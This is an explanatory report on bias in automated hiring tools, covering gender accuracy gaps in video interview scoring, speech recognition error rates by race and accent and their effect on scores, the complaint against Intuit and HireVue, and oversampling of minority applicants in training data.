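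Matching can't correct label bias, though. If raters marked women too low, the algorithm would treat them as equal to less deserving men. Matching also discarded the interviews of 203 women, which could have helped train the models. Booth and colleagues did not train a comparison model on all 727 men and women, so their results don't show whether matching widened or narrowed the gap.

### Accuracy by type of input

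Software turned each interview into about 6,000 inputs. Around 5,650 were verbal, mostly counts of words and short phrases. Another 125 described qualities of the voice, such as loudness, and 250 described facial expressions and body movement. Booth and colleagues trained random forests on each type of input separately and on all of them together.

The researchers split the 524 people into five parts, trained a model on four and used it to score the fifth, then rotated the parts until everyone had a score from a model that had not trained on their interview. They repeated this 100 times with new random splits. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the raters put people in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

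| Inputs | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy gap, women minus men | How well the inputs reveal gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Vocal | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Visual | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Combined | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

The last column comes from separate models used to distinguish men from women. It gives the probability that such a model ranks a randomly chosen woman and man in the correct order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

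Adding voice and video to the words raised accuracy by only 0.01 and more than doubled the gap. In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) studied models that predict cognitive ability from interviews. They too found that words predicted best and that voice and video added nothing.

The gap isn't simply larger when the inputs reveal more about gender. Vocal inputs identified gender almost perfectly, but the gap for visual inputs was twice as large as the gap for vocal ones. The gap may arise because the same behaviour goes with different ratings for men and women, or because the software records men's voices and faces less accurately. Raters may also be less consistent about men, but rating noise alone would produce the combined gap only if women's ratings were about one and a half times as reliable as men's, which would be a large difference.

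### Adjusting the inputs and removing them

Booth and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the gender information in the inputs. One, gender-norming, restates each input relative to other people of the same gender. For example, anyone whose voice is one standard deviation louder than the average for their gender gets a loudness value of 1. The team tested this only as research, since US law forbids adjusting employment test scores by group.

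The researchers' alternative was to remove inputs that helped predict gender. They trained a model to predict it, dropped the ten most helpful inputs, and repeated this until none remained. They then went back to the set from which gender was closest to unpredictable. That set contained about 3,760 verbal inputs, 8 vocal inputs and almost no visual ones.

| Inputs | Accuracy after norming | Gap after norming | Accuracy after removal | Gap after removal |
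|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Vocal | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Visual | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Combined | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Norming did not narrow any of the gaps. It gives men and women the same average and spread on every input, but it doesn't change how strongly an input correlates with the ratings within each gender. If loudness predicts women's ratings better than men's, it will still do so after norming.

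Norming also made gender easier to detect from words, raising the figure in the last column of the earlier table from 0.73 to 0.99. Booth and colleagues attribute this failure to differences in how men and women speak, but the arithmetic of norming may explain it better. Most people never say most words. Suppose women use a word 0.2 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and men use it 0.1 times, with a standard deviation of 0.4. After norming, a woman who never says the word gets −0.40 and a man who never says it gets −0.25, so even the word's absence identifies the speaker's gender.

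Removing inputs closed the combined gap, but accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38, probably more for women than for men. Booth and colleagues give only the overall correlation and the gap. If the two genders' correlations lie equally far above and below the overall figure, accuracy fell for both, from about 0.50 to 0.38 for women and from about 0.41 to 0.38 for men. An employer who used all the verbal inputs and no others would have a gap of 0.04 and an accuracy of 0.45.

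When the visual models had almost no inputs left, their accuracy dropped to 0.07, yet the gap stayed at 0.15. Booth and colleagues suggest that the low accuracy may have caused the gap. A model with so few inputs should rank both men and women nearly at random, so a gap of this size may largely reflect which people happened to be in the sample.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The combined model was more accurate for women in all 100 repetitions, and the gap had a standard deviation of only 0.03. This consistency is weaker evidence than it appears because every repetition used the same 524 people. If the men in this sample happened to be unusually hard to score, they would be hard to score in every split. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their standard deviations reflect only the randomness of training and are lower bounds on the variation to expect elsewhere.

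They don't estimate how much the gap would vary between samples of people, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation. Fisher's approximation converts each correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

and the standard error of the difference between two groups' z values is about

√[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

For two groups of 262, the standard error is 0.088. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The next table is again based on the assumption that the two genders' correlations are equally far from the overall correlation.

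| Inputs | Gap in correlation | Gap in z | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Vocal | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Visual | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Combined | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

None of the gaps is significant. For the combined inputs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.23, so the model could be slightly better for men in the wider population or much better for women. A study would need about 1,200 people of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.09. The calculation understates the uncertainty a little because it treats the trained models as fixed, though a different sample would have produced different models.

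A more direct method is to resample the participants, as Wang, Che and colleagues did in *E-AVI* (2026) for a system that scored interviews with hotel employees. They drew participants at random from the test set 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlation each time. The correlation was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.71. The test set contained only about a tenth of the 101 employees, and Wang and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for other splits, hotels or populations. Booth and colleagues could have calculated an interval for their gap by resampling men and women separately in the same way.

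Chance also affects their results on selection. They simulated an employer who advances the top 10% of the 524 people. The adverse impact ratio, which they always calculate by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher, averaged 0.76 for the combined model and 0.52 for the visual one. Because of that method, any random imbalance between men and women pushes the ratio below 1. A lottery that picked 52 people regardless of gender would average about 0.82 and fall below 0.8 nearly half the time, so the combined model's 0.76 is weak evidence of unfairness. The visual model's 0.52 is stronger evidence, because a lottery would produce a ratio that low only about 2% of the time.

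### The same team's unmatched sample

In a companion paper, *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues left the numbers of men and women unequal. They trained random forests on interviews with 511 college students, 62% of them women, to predict hireability and six other traits as judged by trained raters. The last column below applies Fisher's approximation to about 317 women and 190 men, which gives a standard error of 0.092.

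| Trait | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Women minus men, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.54 | −1.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.8 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.39 | 0.43 | −0.5 |
| Hireability | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.1 |
| Emotional stability | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.8 |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.23 | 1.3 |

The smaller group's scores were not consistently less accurate. Scores for men were more accurate than scores for women on extraversion but less accurate on conscientiousness. Booth and colleagues say gaps of this size should raise suspicion and be investigated further, but none of the seven gaps is statistically significant. If there were no real gaps and the traits were independent, at least one gap as large as the one for extraversion would appear by chance about half the time.

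The hireability gap of 0.09 in women's favour has disappeared. This is not an independent replication, because the two studies used the same interview questions, report the same rater reliability and may share participants. Their models were also tuned differently. Still, a gap that disappears after such modest changes is weak evidence for claims about men and women in general.

The hireability model did change who would be selected. Raters' scores put 10% of each gender in the top tenth, whereas the model's scores put 11% of women and 8% of men there, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. The model's top tenth had about 36 women and 15 men, and replacing four of those women with men would have made the two rates equal. Women's average was 0.11 standard deviations above men's in the ratings and 0.37 above in the model's scores. Part of this increase arose because the model's scores varied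 less than the ratings, so the same difference in points equals more standard deviations.

### Hospitality students and powerful speech

Booth and colleagues describe the result of an earlier study differently in their two papers. In the matched study, they say the earlier model's predictions were more accurate for men, but in the companion paper, they say the earlier system often rated men substantially higher than women. *Training on the Job* (Muralidhar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016), the study they cite, supports only the first description. It reports no significant difference between men's and women's ratings and does not compare the average scores that the system gave them.

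Muralidhar and colleagues recorded 169 mock interviews with 100 students at a hospitality school, 69 of whom took part twice. Five psychology students watched the first two minutes of each interview and rated ten qualities, such as enthusiasm and competence. The inputs covered only the nonverbal behaviour of the applicant and the interviewer, including pauses, loudness, nodding and movement.

The accuracy measure was R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains. It is negative when the predictions are worse than giving everyone the average rating. Across the ten qualities, R² ranged from 0.13 to 0.46 for men and never exceeded 0.12 for women. For overall impression, the models explained 44% of the variation in men's ratings and 6% in women's.

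The inputs seem to have contained less information about women's ratings than about men's. Measures of silence correlated with the overall impression of men at between −0.47 and −0.67, but at only −0.23 for women. Loudness and time spent talking also mattered more for men. A shortage of women can't explain the lower accuracy for women, since they gave 96 of the 169 interviews. A pooled formula can't explain it either, because Muralidhar and colleagues reported separate analyses of men's and women's interviews.

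Psychologists call this style of talking "powerful speech." Muralidhar and colleagues suggest that raters rewarded men for it because it fits a stereotype of men, and cared less about it in women. What impressed raters about women may have been their words or facial expressions, which the models did not use. Adding more women to the sample would not have supplied that information.

This gap is harder to attribute to chance than the one in the matched study. If R² is treated as a squared correlation, the difference in overall impression is about 3.5 standard errors, or about 2.6 if each student is counted only once. However, the analysis may have inflated the gap in two ways. A student's other interview could be in the training data, which may have helped the model recognise that student. The paper also reports the best of several methods separately for each gender.

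Booth and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which vocal and visual inputs worked better for women. The studies differ in many ways that could matter. For example, the hospitality students spoke to an interviewer in person, mostly in French, while Booth's participants recorded their answers alone.

### Grading errors by race and gender

The best breakdown by race comes from *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020). All three authors worked for Aspiring Minds, a vendor of hiring tests. The study used 5,845 videos from 810 jobseekers, about half of them from India and most of the rest from the United States and Britain. At least five raters scored each video from 0 to 4 on positive emotion, confidence and engagement.

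The table shows the average size of the models' errors in points. "Asian" excludes candidates from India, whom the authors counted separately.

| Group | Share of candidates | Positive emotion | Confidence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52.3% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Women | 47.7% | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Indian | 50.7% | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| White | 23.3% | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Asian | 8.8% | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
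| African American | 7.5% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Other | 9.6% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

African American candidates, the smallest group, had the smallest errors for confidence and engagement, while the largest group, Indian candidates, had the largest errors for confidence. The difference of 0.13 points between them was statistically significant, though Singhania and colleagues consider its size borderline. A small share of the data therefore did not lead to larger errors here.

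That doesn't necessarily mean the models worked better for African American candidates. The average error tends to be smaller when a group's ratings vary less, because even giving everyone the group's average would then be close. A narrower range of ratings also lowers the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, so a group can have both a smaller average error and a weaker correlation. Singhania and colleagues don't report the spread of ratings by group or the correlation by race.

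The study also had only 61 African American candidates, so each test set, which held 30% of all candidates, included about 18 of them. The researchers averaged results over 20 random splits, but these reuse the same people. They also compressed the voice inputs with a method designed to represent combinations of race and gender about equally well, which may have helped the smaller groups.

### How far to trust the raters

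All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human ratings. Singhania and colleagues chose raters from several racial backgrounds and removed those who disagreed too much with the others. This makes the average rating more stable, but it can't remove a prejudice that most raters share, and it may exclude someone who disagreed for a good reason.

Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, looked for such prejudices in 1,887 recorded answers from 254 people. Five raters had scored the answers with a reliability of 0.79. Two other people labelled each interviewee's gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and any visible facial stigma, as well as the room and wall behind them. A random forest used only these labels to predict whether an answer was rated above or below the median. When it predicted a rating above the median, it was right 74% of the time,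 compared with about 51% for guessing.

This suggests that appearance and background influenced the ratings, but the test has a serious weakness. Each person gave up to eight answers, and these could appear in both the training and test data with identical labels. A combination of age, weight, accent and wallpaper may identify one interviewee, so the model could have relied partly on raters' scores for that person's other answers. Logistic regression, a simpler method that is less able to memorise combinations, was right only 58% of the time. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to new interviewees and that some labels may stand in for qualities relevant to the job.

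The raters' characteristics can also matter. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in the United States and India using 100 of the Aspiring Minds interviews. The researchers randomly assigned graders to read the answers, listen to them or watch the video, and gave them questionnaires on topics such as trust in feelings, nationalism and women's rights. They found systematic differences between graders, some of which a model could take into account if developers measured them before training. Aspiring Minds supplied the data, had the chance to review the paper, and employed two of the authors.

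Professional recruiters don't necessarily agree with each other more than trained students do. In *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), five recruiters rated 646 mock applicants for a management traineeship, with at least two recruiters rating each applicant. Their ratings of interview performance had a reliability of 0.38 if how harsh or lenient a recruiter was overall counts as error, and 0.58 if only the order of the applicants matters. Psychologists with nine hours of training rated the same applicants' personalities much more consistently.

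Gender also accounted for about 2% of the variation in recruiters' ratings of interview performance, after allowing for age, education and ethnicity. This could be label bias or a real difference in performance. None of the studies that trained scoring models on interviews reports rater reliability separately for men and women, so we cannot tell how much of any gender gap comes from noisier ratings.

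### Newer interview datasets

Interview scoring has improved since 2021, but recent papers often leave out accuracy by group. Wang and colleagues tested their system on hotel interviews and on a public dataset of more than 300 people, where it achieved a rank correlation of 0.54. They don't report separate figures for men and women on either dataset.

Zhang and colleagues' sample of 309 men, 309 women and 28 non-binary people is unusually well suited to a replication. They compared more than 20 models that predict personality ratings, but published only the average error over everyone. Their test set of 130 people would contain about 62 men and 62 women. If a model's overall correlation were 0.46, as in the matched study, the accuracy gap between men and women would have to be about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Scoring everyone in rotation, as Booth and colleagues did, would use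 all 618 men and women and lower that threshold to about 0.12.

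## Speech recognition errors in automated interview scoring

In the matched interview study, applicants' words predicted their ratings better than their voices or faces did. Scoring models usually get those words from speech recognition software, which makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. A developer can therefore collect a proportional sample of interviews and still train the model on less accurate transcripts of the minority's answers.

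### From voice to score

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how one widely used commercial system scores interviews. A speech recogniser from another company, Rev.ai, transcribes the recording. A language model adapted from Facebook's RoBERTa converts each answer into 768 numbers. A regression model then combines these numbers into a score for a competency such as adaptability or problem solving.

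Rev.ai's speech recogniser was trained on more than 50,000 hours of speech with human transcripts, while the scoring model was trained on expert ratings of HireVue's own interviews. In a guide for corporate buyers, HireVue reports that its latest rating sample is 42% White, 26% Hispanic, 20% Black and 12% Asian. The make-up of this sample has no effect on how well Rev.ai transcribes anyone, even if it exactly matches that of an employer's applicants.

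HireVue dropped video inputs from new models in 2020. In *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology*, Zuloaga (2021) announced that the company would also drop tone of voice and pauses, which added little predictive value. HireVue now tells buyers that its interview scores ignore accent and dialect because the scoring uses only text. But an accent can still affect the score by causing transcription errors in that text.

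Tay and colleagues call this a bias in feature computing, meaning that the software that produces the inputs works less well for one group. It is one way a group can get noisier inputs, and collecting more interviews in the same proportions won't remove the bias.

### Measuring transcription errors

Researchers usually compare a machine transcript with a human one and calculate the word error rate:

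word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with other words, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript.

For example, many speakers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, shorten some groups of consonants at the ends of words, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites earlier research in which this feature was the most common cause of recognition errors for these speakers. Suppose an applicant says "I told the customer that we would hold the order" and the recogniser produces "I toll the customer that we would hole order". The recogniser has replaced two of the ten words and dropped one, so the word error rate is 3/10, or 0.30.

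The error rate weights every word equally. A scoring model that counts words about customers and orders would lose nothing in this example, because the recogniser transcribed "customer" and "order" correctly. If the recogniser had instead garbled "customer", "hold" and "order", the error rate would still be 0.30, but the model would have lost most of the information it uses.

### Error rates by race and accent

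*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The error rate exceeded 0.5 in 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

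Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers when both said identical short phrases, which points to pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary or grammar. According to *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, the likely cause is that the developers trained their recognisers on too little speech from Black people. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) also attributes such gaps mainly to unbalanced training data. If so, a group can be proportionally represented in the interview data but under-represented in the recogniser's training data.

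Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020. The next table shows word error rates in per cent from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026). The top row is wav2vec2, an older design.

| Recogniser | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| granite-speech-8b | 7.6 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
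| canary-qwen-2.5b | 4.9 | 11.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| qwen3-asr-1.7b | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Black speakers have the highest error rate in every row. The difference between the error rates for Black and white speakers fell from 15.3 percentage points in the top row to 5.7 in the bottom row, but the ratio rose from 1.6 to 3.0. The difference in points probably matters more for an interview score, because it determines how many extra words the model loses.

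A shortage of training speech can't easily explain every difference in the table. Whisper's error rate is almost three times as high for white speakers as for Asian speakers, and its developers are unlikely to have had too few recordings of white people. The groups' recordings may differ in sound quality or topic.

Error rates also vary by accent, and a larger model is not always more accurate. On Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 7.5% for US accents, 13.0% for African accents and 19.0% for Indian accents. The smaller whisper-medium was worse for US accents, at 8.8%, but better for Indian accents, at 13.2%. *Fair or Fare?* (Dubois, Holliday and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic captions for 846 TED speakers and found them less accurate for men and for non-native speakers of English.

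The choice of recogniser can matter more than the speaker's group. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares speech recognisers from four companies on speakers from the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, an Indigenous people.

| Recogniser | White | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
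| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's recogniser was more accurate for its worst group than any of the others were for white speakers. An employer using one of the others could therefore reduce errors for every group by switching to Amazon's, although a gap between groups would remain.

HireVue says it chose Rev.ai partly for this reason. In the company's own tests, Rev.ai's error rates for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants ranged from 7% to 10%, while the alternatives' error rates ranged from 15% to 30%. HireVue doesn't say which group had which rate, so the gap between Black and White applicants could be up to 3 percentage points.

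### Interview scores from human and machine transcripts

Koenecke and colleagues warned that recognition errors might harm Black applicants when employers score interviews automatically, but they did not test any interview scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) tested such scores in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, which the *Journal of Applied Psychology* published online in October 2024 and in print in 2025.

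The researchers used two samples of mock video interviews, of 1,014 and 414 people. They obtained five transcripts of the interviews, one from human transcribers and four from automatic methods, and trained and tested scoring models on each kind. They then compared people who spoke English as a second language with other speakers, people of colour with white people, Black people with white people, and men with women.

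The commercial recognisers were significantly less accurate for one of the groups in nearly all of these comparisons, and the size of the difference varied between services. Hickman and colleagues then checked whether the accuracy of the models' scores, measured by correlation, differed between groups, and whether the gap between the groups' scores was larger or smaller than in the original scores. They found no meaningful bias of either kind.

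The human transcripts make this a strong design. If an accuracy gap appears with both human and machine transcripts of the same interviews, the recogniser can't be its main cause. Comparing the two sets of transcripts is also less affected by chance than comparing men and women in a single set of scores, because both sets come from the same people.

### Why the errors might not reach the score

Scattered mistakes may do little harm when a model relies on word counts from a whole interview. In an invented example, applicants use words about teamwork 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and this count correlates with their ratings at 0.45. The recogniser catches each of these words with probability q, independently of the others. If it catches 90% of them for the majority and 80% for the minority, the error rate is twice as high for the minority. The variance of the recorded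 count is

100q² + 20q(1 − q)

The 100q² part of the variance comes from real differences between applicants, and the rest is noise from the recogniser. For the minority, the two parts are 64 and 3.2, so real differences still account for about 95% of the variance. The next table shows the resulting correlation with the ratings.

| Teamwork words the recogniser catches | Correlation with ratings |
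|---|---|
| All | 0.450 |
| 90% | 0.445 |
| 80% | 0.439 |
| 80% on average, but varying between speakers | 0.408 |

Doubling the error rate opens an accuracy gap of only 0.006, which no interview study would detect. The bottom row is more worrying, with a gap of 0.037. It assumes that the share of words caught has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among minority applicants, so the recogniser transcribes some of them well and others badly. Koenecke and colleagues found this kind of variation among Black speakers, whose median error rate was 0.20 in Rochester, New York, and 0.38 in Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used more features of the dialect.

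Missing words can also lower a group's average score. If two equally good applicants each say 20 teamwork words, the recogniser would record 18 for the majority applicant and 16 for the minority applicant. With the majority's formula, the minority applicant's score would then be lower by about a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation. Developers can reduce this effect by dividing each count by the length of the transcript, which corrects for words the recogniser drops but not for words it replaces.

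Training on machine transcripts may also help. If the recogniser regularly turns "told" into "toll", the model can learn to give "toll" a weight similar to that of "told". This works less well in a pooled model if "toll" appears mostly in the minority's transcripts, because the model has few examples from which to learn its weight.

### What the null result leaves open

Finding "no meaningful bias" in these samples doesn't rule out a modest bias. If the 414 people were split into two equal groups and the overall correlation were 0.45, the accuracy gap between the groups would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. With 1,014 people, it would have to reach about 0.10. Comparing human and machine transcripts of the same interviews can reveal smaller effects. However, comparisons involving a small group, such as Black interviewees, are less precise than these figures suggest.

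The comparisons also did not cover deaf people or people with speech impairments. Recognisers may get far more of their words wrong, and an average over a large group is weak evidence about an applicant whose transcript is half wrong. The result applies to models trained on transcripts from the same recogniser they use for scoring, so an employer who changes recognisers without retraining the model can't rely on it. It may not extend to language models that read the transcript as a whole.

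### Tutors whose words were lost

Recognition errors affected scores in a study of mathematics tutors. *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) examined a system that gives tutors feedback on how often they use helpful techniques, such as asking a student to explain an answer. Whisper transcribes each tutor's speech, and a model based on RoBERTa then classifies each utterance by the technique it contains, if any.

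The researchers matched Black and white tutors' utterances on length, sound quality and the speaker's age and pronouns. Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for Black tutors and 0.39 for white tutors. As in the 2020 study, the gap persisted when both groups said the same phrases.

The next table shows how this affected the feedback. F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

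| Source | F1, white tutors | F1, Black tutors | Utterances with a technique, white | Utterances with a technique, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | – | – | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Model, human transcripts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Model, Whisper transcripts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 19.8% | 20.2% |

According to the human coders, Black tutors used the techniques more often than white tutors. With Whisper's transcripts, that lead almost disappeared, so someone checking only for a score gap between the groups would have found nothing wrong.

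The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 7,292 utterances came from only 13 Black and 13 white tutors, and the difference the coders found between the groups was not statistically significant. The odds of a wrong classification were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors with Whisper's transcripts and 1.31 times as high with human transcripts. Only the 1.50 was statistically significant, but the two figures are close.

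Several differences could explain why the errors mattered here and not in the interviews. The average utterance lasted about 3.4 seconds, so losing a single word such as "why" could change the classification, whereas interview scores are based on several full answers. Whisper also made many errors on both groups. Finally, the model was trained on human transcripts but applied to machine ones. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, because training on both kinds of transcript raised F1 for Black tutors only from 0.51 to 0.52 and narrowed the gap mainly by lowering F1 for white tutors from 0.54 to 0.51.

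Ezema and colleagues had more success when they improved the recogniser by training Whisper further on about 8,000 utterances from each group. On the utterances used to test the feedback model, the word error rate fell from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors. F1 rose to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors.

A balanced sample reduced the gap in transcription errors from 12 points to 7. But Whisper had already learned from far more speech, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a recogniser learned from balanced data from the start. The extra utterances also came from the same pool of tutors as the test utterances, so the improvement might be smaller for new speakers.

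### Interviews the software can't score

A very poor transcript may leave an applicant with no score at all. HireVue says on its help pages that transcription may be less accurate for people with a speech impediment, and that they may receive an "Insufficient Data Error" instead of an inaccurate score. It also lists a very strong accent among the common causes of unusable transcripts. If one answer fails the quality check, the whole interview fails.

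Failing a whole interview because one answer fails widens small gaps between groups. Suppose an interview has five questions, and each answer fails independently with a probability of 1% for most applicants and 5% for those with a strong accent. About 5% of interviews would then fail for most applicants, compared with 23% for those with a strong accent.

HireVue removed answers with audio problems or too few words from its training data. If the test data also lacks such answers, the reported correlation of 0.69 between the model's scores and expert ratings applies only to people whose speech the recogniser can transcribe, and may make the model look more accurate than it is. The filtering could also leave some groups underrepresented, even if the original sample was proportional.

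### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit on behalf of D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, sets out her side of the case in *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025).

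D.K. had held seasonal jobs at Intuit since 2019 and had received positive feedback and bonuses every year. In spring 2024, her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager job, which required a HireVue video interview. According to HR Dive, she says she asked for human-generated captions to follow the instructions and questions. Her lawyers say that Intuit did not provide them and that many of the questions lacked the subtitles it had promised. Intuit rejected her and advised her to "practice active listening".

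The complaint alleges that HireVue's software transcribes deaf accents poorly and disadvantages both deaf and non-white applicants. According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), the complaint cites research in which speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. In the teamwork example, if the software recognised only half the words, an applicant would score about 0.4 standard deviations lower than an equally good majority applicant. A general error rate isn't enough to establish what happened in D.K.'s interview, which would require her recording, the transcript and any score the software produced. Separately, the missing captions could have harmed her answers even if the transcript was perfect.

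The complaint, filed with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleges violations of Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII. HireVue has denied the allegations. As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

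## Adding minority applicants to hiring data

An employer whose data contains few minority applicants, or few successful ones, can raise their share of the training data by oversampling, which usually means repeating existing cases or generating artificial ones. In tests on hiring data, oversampling has made selection rates slightly more equal, and there is some evidence that it also narrows accuracy gaps.

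### Copied and synthetic applicants

Computer scientists first used oversampling to predict rare outcomes. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of construction accidents, about 98% of which are not fatal. A model that always predicts survival is right about 98% of the time but never identifies a fatal accident. Repeating the fatal cases in the training data increases the penalty for missing them, so the model has to learn what sets them apart.

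The simplest method draws existing cases at random, allowing repeats. A popular alternative, SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), picks a case, finds similar cases of the same kind, and creates an artificial one at a random point between the original case and one of the similar ones. Suppose one successful Hispanic applicant used 10 teamwork words and scored 4 for sociability, and another used 20 words and scored 6. A synthetic applicant 30% of the way from the first to the second would have 13 words and a score of 4.6.

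Repeated cases can lead a model to memorise individual applicants. Synthetic cases reduce this risk, but both kinds come from the same few people, so like reweighting they add no new information about the group. Very small groups also need many copies. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2020) describes First Impressions, a public video dataset that includes judgements of whether to invite each person to an interview. The dataset is 86% Caucasian, 11% African American and 3% Asian, so each video of an Asian person would have to appear about 29 times to match the largest group.

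### An experiment with 2,501 applicants

Hickman and Kuruzovich's team used data on 2,501 people who had applied for jobs in a US service industry. About 37% were White, 28% Black and 19% Hispanic. The applicants had filled in a questionnaire with 16 scales on traits such as sociability and work ethic, and had recorded answers to five interview questions, which software transcribed. The ground truth was whether the employer passed or rejected each applicant at screening.

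The employer had passed 60% of White applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. The adverse impact ratio relative to White applicants was therefore 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

The researchers changed these ratios in the training data to 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4. For the lowest value they removed successful Black and Hispanic applicants, and for the others they added copies or synthetic versions of them. The full sample had about 326 successful Black applicants and 177 successful Hispanic applicants. A ratio of 1 requires adding roughly 250 and 275 more, respectively. At 1.4, the average successful Hispanic applicant would count about nine times.

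In half of the tests, the researchers also made the three groups equal in size. They combined these variations with 11 algorithms and 14 sets of inputs, and trained each combination three times, holding back a different third of the applicants for testing each time. This produced 9,702 models, including those trained on the original data. The test data kept the original decisions and proportions.

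The next table shows the most accurate model for each type of input when the employer advances the top half of applicants. "Equalised" means the training data had a ratio of 1.

| Inputs | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, equalised | Black/White ratio, original data | Black/White ratio, equalised | Hispanic/White ratio, original data | Hispanic/White ratio, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
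| Questionnaire | 60.2% | 58.7% | 0.627 | 0.715 | 0.674 | 0.720 |
| Interview transcripts | 69.6% | 69.7% | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.625 | 0.647 |
| Both | 70.6% | 69.3% | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.611 | 0.649 |

Removing all adverse impact from the training data raised the adverse impact ratios of the best model, which used both types of input, by only 0.03 to 0.04. Its ratio for Black applicants was still below the employer's own 0.77. Even when Black and Hispanic applicants passed 40% more often than White applicants in the training data, the model's ratio for all non-White applicants rose only from 0.688 to 0.788, and its accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. The ratio of the model that used only transcripts rose almost as much, by 0.091, and its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

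Averages over all the models look more favourable. The average transcript model trained on the original data had a Black/White ratio of 0.869, but was right only 62.5% of the time. A model that guesses at random selects from every group at about the same rate, so inaccurate models can have high ratios without scoring answers more fairly.

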